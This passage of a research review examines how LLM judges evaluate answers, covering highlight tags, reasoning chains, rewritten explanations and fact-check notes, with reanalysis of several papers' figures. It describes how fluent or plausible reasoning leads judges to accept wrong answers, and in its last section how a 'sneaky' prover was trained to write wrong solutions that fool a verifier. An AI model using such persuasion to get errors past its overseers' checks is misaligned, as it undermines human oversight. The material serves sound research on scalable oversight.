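With highlights, people became clearly more lenient, but the model judges changed in different ways. The two OpenAI models also became more lenient, accepting more correct answers and more wrong ones, and DeepSeek R1 did so very slightly. Both Gemini models became stricter. Llama judged both correct and wrong answers more accurately, with nearly all of its improvement on wrong answers.

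Screenshots brought no consistent improvement either.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.5% → 54.0% | 58.0% → 67.1% | 64.8% → 60.5% | −4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6% → 86.8% | 34.8% → 36.4% | 61.2% → 61.6% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.2% → 86.4% | 43.2% → 43.2% | 63.2% → 64.8% | +1.6 |
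| GPT-4o | 95.2% → 96.0% | 43.2% → 36.0% | 69.2% → 66.0% | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 57.2% → 48.4% | 59.6% → 52.8% | 58.4% → 50.6% | −7.8 |

The average change was −2.6 points. Llama gained the most from highlights in text and lost the most from them in images, where it was close to guessing anyway. GPT-4o's four figures for images are identical to those for text, which seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence. Without GPT-4o, the average change is −2.5 points.

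The published table has other mistakes. Four of its differences don't match the percentages they come from, though each is off by less than half a point. The averages in the bottom row are off by more. They match the averages for the first four judges, without DeepSeek R1 and Llama.

| Average change, in points | As printed | All judges |
|---|---|---|
| Text, correct answers | −1.94 | −1.0 |
| Text, wrong answers | −1.27 | +0.9 |
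| Images, correct answers | −3.69 | −4.6 |
| Images, wrong answers | +0.87 | −0.7 |

Two of the four averages change sign when all the judges are included. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that highlights have no consistent effect on judges, and the corrected figures support that conclusion just as well.

### How much of the variation could be chance

Each percentage comes from about 250 answers. If a judge is right on 60% of them, the 95% margin for the difference between two such percentages is

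1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 250) ≈ 8.6 points

treating the highlighted and plain answers as separate samples. Five of the 22 differences in acceptance or rejection are larger than this. In text, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 10.5 points fewer correct answers and Llama rejected 12.4 points more wrong ones. In images, Flash accepted 17.5 points fewer correct answers and rejected 9.1 points more wrong ones, and Llama accepted 8.8 points fewer correct answers.

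With 22 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result beyond a 95% margin. There were five, so highlights probably did change how some judges behaved. But only the 17.5-point drop in performance remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Llama's improvement on wrong answers, the best result for highlights in the experiment, is not significant after that correction.

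The ±8.6-point margin may also be too wide. The judges saw the same answers in both versions, so a more powerful test would use only the answers on which a judge changed its verdict. GPT-4o accepted 18 more of the 250 wrong answers when they had highlights. That increase would also be statistically significant on its own if GPT-4o changed its verdict on no more than about 84 of the 250. GPT-4o may therefore have become more lenient for the same reasons as people. Settling this would require the individual verdicts, and preferably several runs, because a judge can change its verdict between runs even when the text stays the same.

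The precision of the average effect depends as much on the variation between judges as on the number of answers. Treating the six text judges as a sample of similar models gives an average change in balanced accuracy of −0.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely for such models, but a gain or loss of two or three points remains possible. Nguyen and colleagues say that HoT "does not hurt" judges, which is a little stronger than these results support.

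### What the null result covers

Highlights failed to help the model judges, even though the judges had a lot of room to improve. Without highlights, their balanced accuracy in text was between 64% and 69%, while people reached 75.5% on answers from the same two datasets. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most of the errors lay outside the tags, which fits the faulty multiplication, the missing subtraction and the missed field goal. Testing this explanation properly would require sorting the wrong answers by type of error and checking whether highlights helped with those involving a tagged fact. A benefit for those errors could easily disappear in an average over all 250.

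The prompt may also have limited the effect, because it didn't explain what the tags meant or how to use them, whereas people saw an example and two practice questions in their own format. A judge told to look for unused tags might do better. The instruction to solve the problem might also have made the highlights less relevant, because a judge that works out its own answer can compare it with the one given.

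Highlights may help a model less than a person. They let people skip text, and the clearest benefit in the experiment with people was speed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models can process dense text without the difficulty people have. Any benefit to a model is more likely on DROP, which has longer passages, than on the short maths problems in GSM-Symbolic. The published results combine the two datasets, so a loss on GSM-Symbolic could hide a benefit on DROP.

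Some of the labels may be unreliable too. One answer labeled correct credits Josh Freeman, a quarterback, with a 45-yard field goal. The passage doesn't clearly state who kicked it, but it credits two of the team's other field goals to the kicker, Connor Barth. The mistake comes from the question, which refers to "Josh Freeman's field goal". A careful judge could reject this answer and lose a point. Many labels like this would lower every judge's score and make a real effect of highlights harder to detect.

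The judge models are now old. All date from 2024 except DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025. Nguyen and colleagues' paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but this expanded version has the same six judges and the same results as the earlier one. There seems to be no published replication with 2026 models.

More recent work on related questions gives no strong reason to expect a different result. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that, across seven models and five benchmarks, changing the style of an explanation or how confident it sounded did not help raters detect errors. Those were changes to wording, so the result applies to tags only by analogy. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a judge decides whether a mathematical statement in a formal language means the same as the original in ordinary language. Adding evidence from a proof checker to the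 judge's prompt left its accuracy about the same (84.0%, compared with 84.5% without it), because the judge already caught most of the errors that the evidence revealed. Highlights could add little to a current model's accuracy for the same reason. It might interpret the tags better than GPT-4o did, but it would probably also catch more of the errors without them.

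## What a judge does when it sees the reasoning behind an answer

In the HoT experiment, the model judges read an answer's reasoning whether or not it was highlighted, so comparing the two versions couldn't show how the reasoning itself affected their verdicts. If reasoning already makes a judge too ready to accept wrong answers, using highlights to make that reasoning easier to follow may not help.

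Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers. The judge had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues tested ten judges on Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA and GSM8K, and six on MATH500 (harder competition maths), using 500 questions from each dataset. They call GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strong judges and the rest weak.

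The judges had to give a verdict immediately, without first reasoning in writing, because this reduced computing costs. A judge that can work through the problem first might be misled less easily by bad reasoning.

### Factual questions

Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the Natural Questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude became stricter when it saw the reasoning, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, but strong judges can sometimes use it as evidence.

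Claude's improvement looks different once correct and wrong answers are separated. Tu and colleagues report each judge's "overconfidence" and "conservativeness", which they define as the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected. But in nearly every row these two figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they must be shares of *all* answers. For Claude without the reasoning, they were 22.0% and 2.2%. Since 23.2% of the answers were correct and 76.8% were wrong,

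true acceptance rate = (23.2 − 2.2) / 23.2 = 90.5%

false acceptance rate = 22.0 / 76.8 = 28.6%

balanced accuracy = (90.5% + 71.4%) / 2 ≈ 81%

With the reasoning, Claude wrongly accepted 5.8% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.2%. That gives a true acceptance rate of 56.0%, a false acceptance rate of 7.6% and a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Claude rejected 81 more of the 384 wrong answers than it did without the reasoning, but also 40 more of the 116 correct ones. Its plain accuracy rose because most of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than Claude did without the reasoning.

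The table gives the converted results for all ten judges. The first value in each pair is without the reasoning.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 95.7% | 49.7% → 85.7% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 67.4% → 55.0% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.5% → 94.0% | 50.0% → 81.0% | 58.0% → 36.4% | 67.2% → 56.5% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
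| Qwen3-32B | 94.8% → 94.0% | 74.7% → 80.5% | 41.4% → 36.8% | 60.0% → 56.7% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.7% → 96.6% | 76.8% → 92.2% | 38.6% → 28.4% | 56.4% → 52.2% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% → 94.0% | 58.1% → 74.5% | 54.0% → 41.4% | 67.9% → 59.7% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM-4-32B | 96.6% → 99.1% | 61.5% → 83.3% | 52.0% → 35.8% | 67.5% → 57.9% | 1.53 → 1.41 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75.0% → 85.3% | 19.3% → 57.0% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 77.9% → 64.2% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
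| GPT-4o | 88.8% → 82.8% | 30.5% → 28.6% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 79.2% → 77.1% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.4% → 75.0% | 45.1% → 23.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 73.2% → 75.8% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% → 56.0% | 28.6% → 7.6% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 80.9% → 74.2% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Balanced accuracy fell for nine of the ten judges when they saw the reasoning. It rose for DeepSeek-V3.1, although that judge's d′ fell slightly. The gain seems to come from its shift from lenient without the reasoning (c = −0.62) to almost exactly neutral with it. All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers with the reasoning, while the three strong judges accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

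d′ fell for all ten judges, which suggests that seeing the reasoning made them worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But with only 116 correct answers, most of the individual falls could be chance, and the judges all saw the same answers, so their results are not independent. Performance also fell on HotpotQA, where balanced accuracy dropped for all nine judges with usable figures (Claude's row seems to repeat some of Llama 3.1 8B's). DeepSeek-V3.1 went from accepting 62% of the correct answers there to accepting 32%.

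Reasoning can mislead a judge or help it. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the answerer was asked about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around a wrong name. A judge that doesn't know the answer will find little to object to. In another example, the answerer gave 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, which was the reference answer. Reasoning like this can help a judge by revealing a doubt that the final answer leaves out.

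### An apparent gain in maths

On GSM8K, all ten judges were more accurate when they saw the reasoning, with Qwen3-8B rising from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a judge could have scored 94.0% by accepting every one. No judge that saw the reasoning beat that score by more than one point.

With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted almost every answer, which made it clearly worse at finding errors. It caught only four of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 18 without the reasoning, and its balanced accuracy fell from 68.1% to 56.6%. The reasoning may still have helped it recognise correct solutions, since it rejected 112 correct answers without the reasoning and only one with it. Its d′ therefore rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, but the second figure is very uncertain because it depends on only five rejections.

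On the full MATH500 set, where 84.8% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 85.0% to 86.6% when it saw the reasoning. On Tu and colleagues' subset of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. Five of the six judges did worse with the reasoning on this subset, including GPT-4o, which fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

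### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

The strong judges were cautious about Qwen3-8B's reasoning on factual questions, but not about DeepSeek-V3.1's. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions correctly. When GPT-4o saw the reasoning behind these answers, its accuracy in judging them fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 17% to 87%. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, because it accepted more of the wrong answers (63%, up from 12%) and fewer of the correct ones.

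These judges had done well without the reasoning, so they must often have known enough to reject the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when it was wrong. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits how the effect varied with the model that wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged answers on Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning of the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models changed its balanced accuracy by +2.6, −0.9 and +1.0 points, respectively. Seeing its own reasoning lowered its balanced accuracy by 28.0 points.

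A judge that uses a small model's reasoning sensibly may therefore fail with a more capable answerer, which is often the one a developer most wants to check. The comparison between answerers isn't perfectly controlled, because Tu and colleagues seem to have used different samples of questions. Qwen3-8B's own accuracy on Natural Questions is 23.2% in the main comparison, but 36.6% and 44.8% in two other experiments. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons of judging with and without reasoning, since each uses the same answers.

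### What makes reasoning convincing

Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to find out which features of reasoning affect a judge. They first added four true statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, to make the text less fluent. Then they made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. (The printed text for the "all wrong" version still contains a true statement.) The table shows the percentage of all answers each judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

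| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | False statements at the start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 39.2 |
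| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

True but irrelevant statements made every judge stricter when placed at the start, and usually had less effect when placed at the end. Making the statements false reduced acceptance further for four judges but raised it for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy are important signals. The results show that judges penalise an obvious disruption, but they don't quite show that fluent text persuades them. The judges that became stricter also didn't necessarily become better at judging. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only five of the 500 answers when the true statements came first, although 224 were correct. The inserted statements were unrelated to the questions, so the experiment can't show how well judges detect a false statement that the answer depends on.

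A more recent experiment separates these effects better. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges questions about images, each with a fixed answer, and changed only the explanation. When the answer came with reasoning, the judges' average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 28.6% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 11.7% for correct ones. The judges became more lenient (the average c fell by 0.45), but their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones showed no clear change (d′ rose by 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.31).

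The judges became lenient when the reasoning supported the particular answer they were judging. Vague text about examining the image carefully made them slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter, so the mere presence of text didn't cause the leniency. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect, on average, as ordinary explanations.

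Explanations sometimes swayed even the better judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted to them, and GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones with them, though it became more lenient on a separate set of images. Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

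Cai and colleagues also tested something close to a highlight. For 240 answers about objects in pictures, they drew a red box around the object the answer named, whether or not it was the right one. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with an explanation and a box. The box barely changed their verdicts on correct answers. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the average rates, was about 80%, 77% and 73% in the three conditions. A box in a picture differs from a tag in a text, but both help a judge find what the answer refers to, and here that made errors harder to catch.

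Judges' written explanations suggest why they accept wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines verdicts on ARC puzzles, in which a model works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of false acceptances, the judge adopted the answerer's rule and followed its worked examples without checking the rule against the held-out grid. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes a similar pattern in o4-mini, an OpenAI model, when it judged altered steps in mathematical reasoning. When the model wrongly accepted a step, it tended to use phrases such as "directly follows". It made this mistake more often on steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and it detected alterations more often in steps with concrete mathematical content that it could check.

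### Errors of omission

A judge that follows the answerer's reasoning can come across a false statement in it, but not a fact that the answerer left out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of error in *Critical or Compliant?*, using moral judgments about 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short description. They altered sound reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people then read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

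People reported an error in 39.4% of the texts with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the error-free texts. Treating these as detection and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.7 for omissions and 1.4 to 1.5 for the other errors.

People also reported omissions more often when the model's moral judgment didn't match the benchmark's label (48% of cases, compared with 31% when it did). False alarms rose from 4% to 27%, so people may have treated a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning.

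Six models had the same weakness, detecting 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. Park and colleagues also ran the test five times with one model on a smaller set. The model identified contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4% of the runs, and it missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs. Asking the same judge again would therefore leave many omissions undetected.

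The wording of the question made a large difference. The table shows results for three prompts, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| What the prompt asked for | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound reasoning | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Any of three defined kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| The same, with special attention to missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

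Defining the kinds of error seems to have improved discrimination a great deal, while the extra instruction about missing premises mainly made the judge more likely to report an error. But the edited texts may have favored the second prompt, because Park and colleagues had screened them with a model judge that used the same definitions. They replaced edits in which that judge didn't find the intended error.

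Some of the omissions may not have been real mistakes either. People often leave out a premise because it is obvious, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have read the gaps this way. They also found that omissions were the most common error in unedited reasoning written by models. The exact rate is unclear because they report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts from six models, but elsewhere report errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's texts.

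Medical notes provide a clearer test, because the source shows exactly which fact is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked judges to compare notes with transcripts of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judge scored the faulty note lower, counting a tie as half, so chance is 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions.

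Asking for completeness, using a numerical score or taking eight verdicts instead of one helped only a little. Fox and colleagues got a much larger improvement by having a model list the important facts in the transcript and check whether each was in the note. On a separate set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 57% on omissions. Giving it a list of facts raised this to 63%, and a system that had to mark each fact present or absent reached 79%. Their best method for single notes still caught only 36.9% of those with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

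Omissions are not always harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. The evidence that omissions are harder for models to catch is more consistent.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It tests whether models can identify text that has been removed from a document. Models do poorly at this, but substantially better when a placeholder marks each gap. This fits the idea that attention has difficulty representing something that isn't there.

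A highlight marks a fact that the answerer noticed, which is the opposite of what a placeholder does. As in the bakery example, overlooked and irrelevant facts are both left untagged, so the judge still has to work out which facts the answer needs. A placeholder for the missing fact would be more useful, but only someone who had already found the error could add it.

The tagged question gives the judge a list of facts, which is part of what worked for Fox and colleagues. But their system made its list from the transcript without seeing the note, so the list could include facts the note left out. In HoT, the answerer makes the list, so the list is likely to miss the same facts as the answer. The judge also doesn't have to give a verdict on each fact. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, those separate verdicts accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

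## Rewriting an explanation so that its errors are easier to catch

HoT adds tags but doesn't change the answerer's wording. A more direct way to help a judge might be to rewrite the explanation, meaning the reasoning the judge sees with the answer, so that mistakes stand out. *Justified or Just Convincing?* compares several ways of doing this. Rewording alone didn't reliably help judges, but they did better when the rewrite added information, such as a conflict with another answer or the result of a fact check.

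### A score for explanations

A judge may do well with an explanation only because the answer was easy to judge anyway. To allow for this, the researchers collected two verdicts on each answer, one from the question and final answer alone and one with the explanation added. They then sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the first verdict was right. Their score, balanced verifiability (v_bal), is the second verdict's accuracy within each group, averaged across the four groups with equal weight.

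Suppose a judge sees 200 answers, of which 150 are correct.

| Answer | First verdict | Number of answers | Second verdict right | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept (right) | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Correct | Reject (wrong) | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Wrong | Reject (right) | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Wrong | Accept (wrong) | 20 | 7 | 35% |

v_bal = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.70

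With the explanation, the judge's plain accuracy is 83% and its balanced accuracy (v_bal) is 76%. Balanced accuracy is lower because it gives the 20 errors the judge missed the first time the same total weight as the 120 correct answers the judge accepted.

v_bal is hard to interpret on its own. A judge that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5, and so does one that ignores the explanation and repeats its first verdict, however accurate that verdict was, because it gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. A judge that ignores the explanation but judges the answers again independently with 80% accuracy scores 0.8. v_bal is more useful for comparing two explanations of the same answers, but even then, like balanced accuracy, it can rise because a judge has become more or less lenient.

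Three small commercial models served as judges: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To find out whether the models judged as people do, the researchers recruited 19 students who had passed a test of maths and English. Each student judged eight answers to competition maths problems without explanations and eight others with them. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. With only about 150 verdicts in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

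The researchers measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models judged the bare answer immediately, kappa was 0.065. It rose to 0.481 when they could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning. When the models were given the explanation, their immediate verdicts reached a kappa of 0.501. In the main experiments, the judges therefore reasoned before the first verdict but not before the second.

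The case for this arrangement is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the 40 answers so that immediate verdicts on the bare answers were wrong about half the time, which made low accuracy and poor agreement almost inevitable. Letting the models reason before the second verdict would also have given nearly the same kappa, 0.488.

The mismatch affects the results. When the models reasoned both times, the explanation raised their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%. Under the chosen arrangement, accuracy stayed at about 85%, because the models no longer reasoned for themselves once they had the explanation. The mismatch matters less when comparing two versions of an explanation, since the judges treat both the same way. The check against students also covered only maths, and a kappa of about 0.5 usually counts as moderate agreement.

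### More training, larger models and better style

The researchers first asked whether a model's explanations become easier to judge as it goes through the usual stages of training. The model learns from a large body of text, then trains on example answers, and then goes through preference training, which steers it towards the kind of answer people prefer. The table shows the results for Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, on GSM8K. The four middle columns give the judges' accuracy when they are given the explanation.

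| Stage | Answerer's accuracy | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Correct, first rejected | Correct, first accepted | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| Example answers | 65.9% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

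Over training, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight combinations of two model families and four benchmarks, which is more favourable to training than the researchers' conclusion that it greatly improves accuracy but barely changes v_bal. In the table, all of the improvement is on correct answers. If we average the two columns for each kind of answer and treat the results as acceptance rates, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.2, while c fell from 0.2 to −0.4. The judges became better at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers, but they also became more lenient and caught slightly fewer errors.

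Preference training seems to have made wrong answers harder for the judges to catch. Among the wrong answers they had first accepted, the share they rejected after reading the explanation fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations hid the errors. But the answerer's error rate had also fallen, from 34% to 18%, and the errors it no longer made may have been the easiest to spot. The measurement is also noisy. Elsewhere in the paper, the same final model scores 0.506 and 0.424 in this group on GSM8K, compared with 0.656 here, and both differences are larger than the fall attributed to preference training.

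A comparison of seven answerers has similar problems. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B had v_bal scores of 0.760 to 0.804, while the four models that the researchers call "frontier" scored 0.569 to 0.653. But one of those four, listed as Qwen3, is the 8-billion-parameter version. The "frontier" models also don't always score lower, since Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on MATH500 (0.833), where it answered 90.3% of the problems correctly.

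Stronger models make fewer errors, and those errors are probably on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3 was right 98.5% of the time on MATH500, so half of its v_bal depends on the few answers it got wrong. To separate the quality of the explanation from the difficulty of the question, different models would have to explain the same wrong answers.

The researchers then had Tulu 3.1 8B rewrite its own explanations and those of two other small answering models, without changing the final answers. It used three styles: numbered steps with one calculation or claim each, formal wording with consistent terms, and a shorter version without repetition or filler.

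On GSM8K, v_bal fell for every combination of style and answerer, by 0.015 to 0.080. On MATH500, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.030. The factual questions came from MMLU, a broad set of academic multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. No style lowered v_bal on MMLU, and the largest gain there was 0.043. Results on TruthfulQA were mixed.

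On GSM8K, rewriting explanations as numbered steps made some errors much harder for judges to catch. Among Llama's wrong answers that the judges had first accepted, the judges rejected 56% after reading the original explanation but only 38% after reading the numbered one, possibly because tidy steps make a bad argument look more careful.

Hedging the explanations also did little to help the judge. If an answerer could identify its likely errors, tentative wording could alert the judge to them. The researchers measured the answerer's confidence in three ways: the probability it assigned to its own text, the confidence it stated, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then reworded the least confident explanations to sound uncertain, varying the share reworded from 0% to 100%.

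v_bal usually peaked when either all or none of the explanations were hedged, most often all, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If low confidence had identified the errors, v_bal should have peaked when only some were hedged. Using confidence to choose among several answers was no more reliable. On MATH500, choosing the answer with the highest probability of "True" raised Llama's accuracy by 4.0 points but lowered v_bal by 0.050.

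### Writing disagreements into the explanation

Reflect-and-rephrase was the first method that worked consistently on maths. A model reads the answer alongside several alternative answers to the same question. It notes whether they agree, where the reasoning differs, which version seems more reliable and which steps may be wrong. It then rewrites the original explanation to include these doubts, without mentioning the alternatives or changing the final answer.

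If the alternatives in the bakery example gave the correct answer of 19, the rewritten explanation would still end with the wrong answer of 24. But it could include a warning that the calculation leaves out the five rolls Mara gave away.

The table gives the changes in v_bal for this method and for the fact-checking method described below. The original scores were 0.734 to 0.778 on maths and 0.625 to 0.685 on factual questions.

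| Method and benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MMLU | +0.036 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

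Reflect-and-rephrase improved all six maths results, by about 0.05 on average. The effect was often largest on errors that had fooled the judges. On GSM8K, the judges rejected 61% of Tulu's wrong answers in this group, up from 42%.

Some of the gain came from the judges becoming stricter. For Llama on MATH500, their accuracy rose by 11 points on wrong answers (averaged over the two groups) but fell by 3.5 points on correct ones. The judges also got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 1.45 to 1.70. For OLMo on MATH500, though, most of the improvement was on correct answers.

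The method didn't carry over to factual questions. On TruthfulQA, the judges rejected only 20% of the wrong Tulu answers they had first accepted, down from 42%. According to the researchers, a model can find an inconsistency in a calculation but can't tell which of two factual claims is false if it doesn't know the fact. The alternatives may also have repeated the same misconception, which would have made the wrong answer look better supported.

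### Marking claims that a stronger model has checked

For factual questions, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to supply the missing knowledge. In oracle-rephrase, Tulu first splits an explanation into separate claims. Claude then labels each claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable. Finally, Tulu rewrites the explanation and adds a visible note in brackets after each claim labeled incorrect or not verifiable. For an incorrect claim, the note briefly describes the problem.

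v_bal rose for all three answerers on both factual benchmarks. For Llama on MMLU, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected after first accepting them rose from 29% to 51%, with almost no change on correct answers. That is a large improvement, but the judges still accepted about half of these errors despite the notes.

Like HoT, oracle-rephrase uses inline markup, but its notes record checks that the answerer didn't make, by a model that knows more. A HoT tag marks only a fact that the answerer used, so tags appear in correct and wrong answers alike. Notes should be more common in wrong answers, which would make the presence of a note evidence that the answer is wrong. The results suggest that a judge can use markup when it contains evidence about correctness.

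These results don't show that the markup itself matters. The researchers didn't test giving the judge the original explanation with a separate list of Claude's findings or, on maths problems, simply showing it the alternative answers. Either might have worked just as well, without the risk that a small model would introduce mistakes while rewriting. A developer can also give the judge retrieved documents, quotations or the results of a program's check directly.

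Oracle-rephrase may also make the problem harder than necessary. It calls Claude once for every claim, though Claude could judge the whole answer in a single call. One of the extracted claims may be the final answer, and a note on that claim would nearly give the judge its verdict. The experiment is better seen as a test of whether good information can help a judge than as a practical design.

### Training answerers to write checkable reasoning

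The methods above all rewrite an explanation after the answerer has finished. Another option is to train the answerer to write reasoning that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. They call the answerer the "prover", the judge the "verifier", and the ease of checking a solution its "legibility".

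The game has several rounds. In each one, the researchers first train a small judge to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then train the answerer by rewarding it for convincing the judge, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next round's judge trains partly on these deceptive solutions. In later rounds, the sneaky answerer needed more training to find a wrong solution that the judge would accept.

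Kirchner and colleagues also paid contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. When the answerer trained only to get the right result, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. The game avoided this, and over its rounds the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful answerer's solutions. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues say may have been flawed.

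A judge with about a thousandth of the answerer's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when the judge was ten times smaller than that. With a judge as large as the answerer, the solutions were accurate but hard for the judge to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky answerer can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it.

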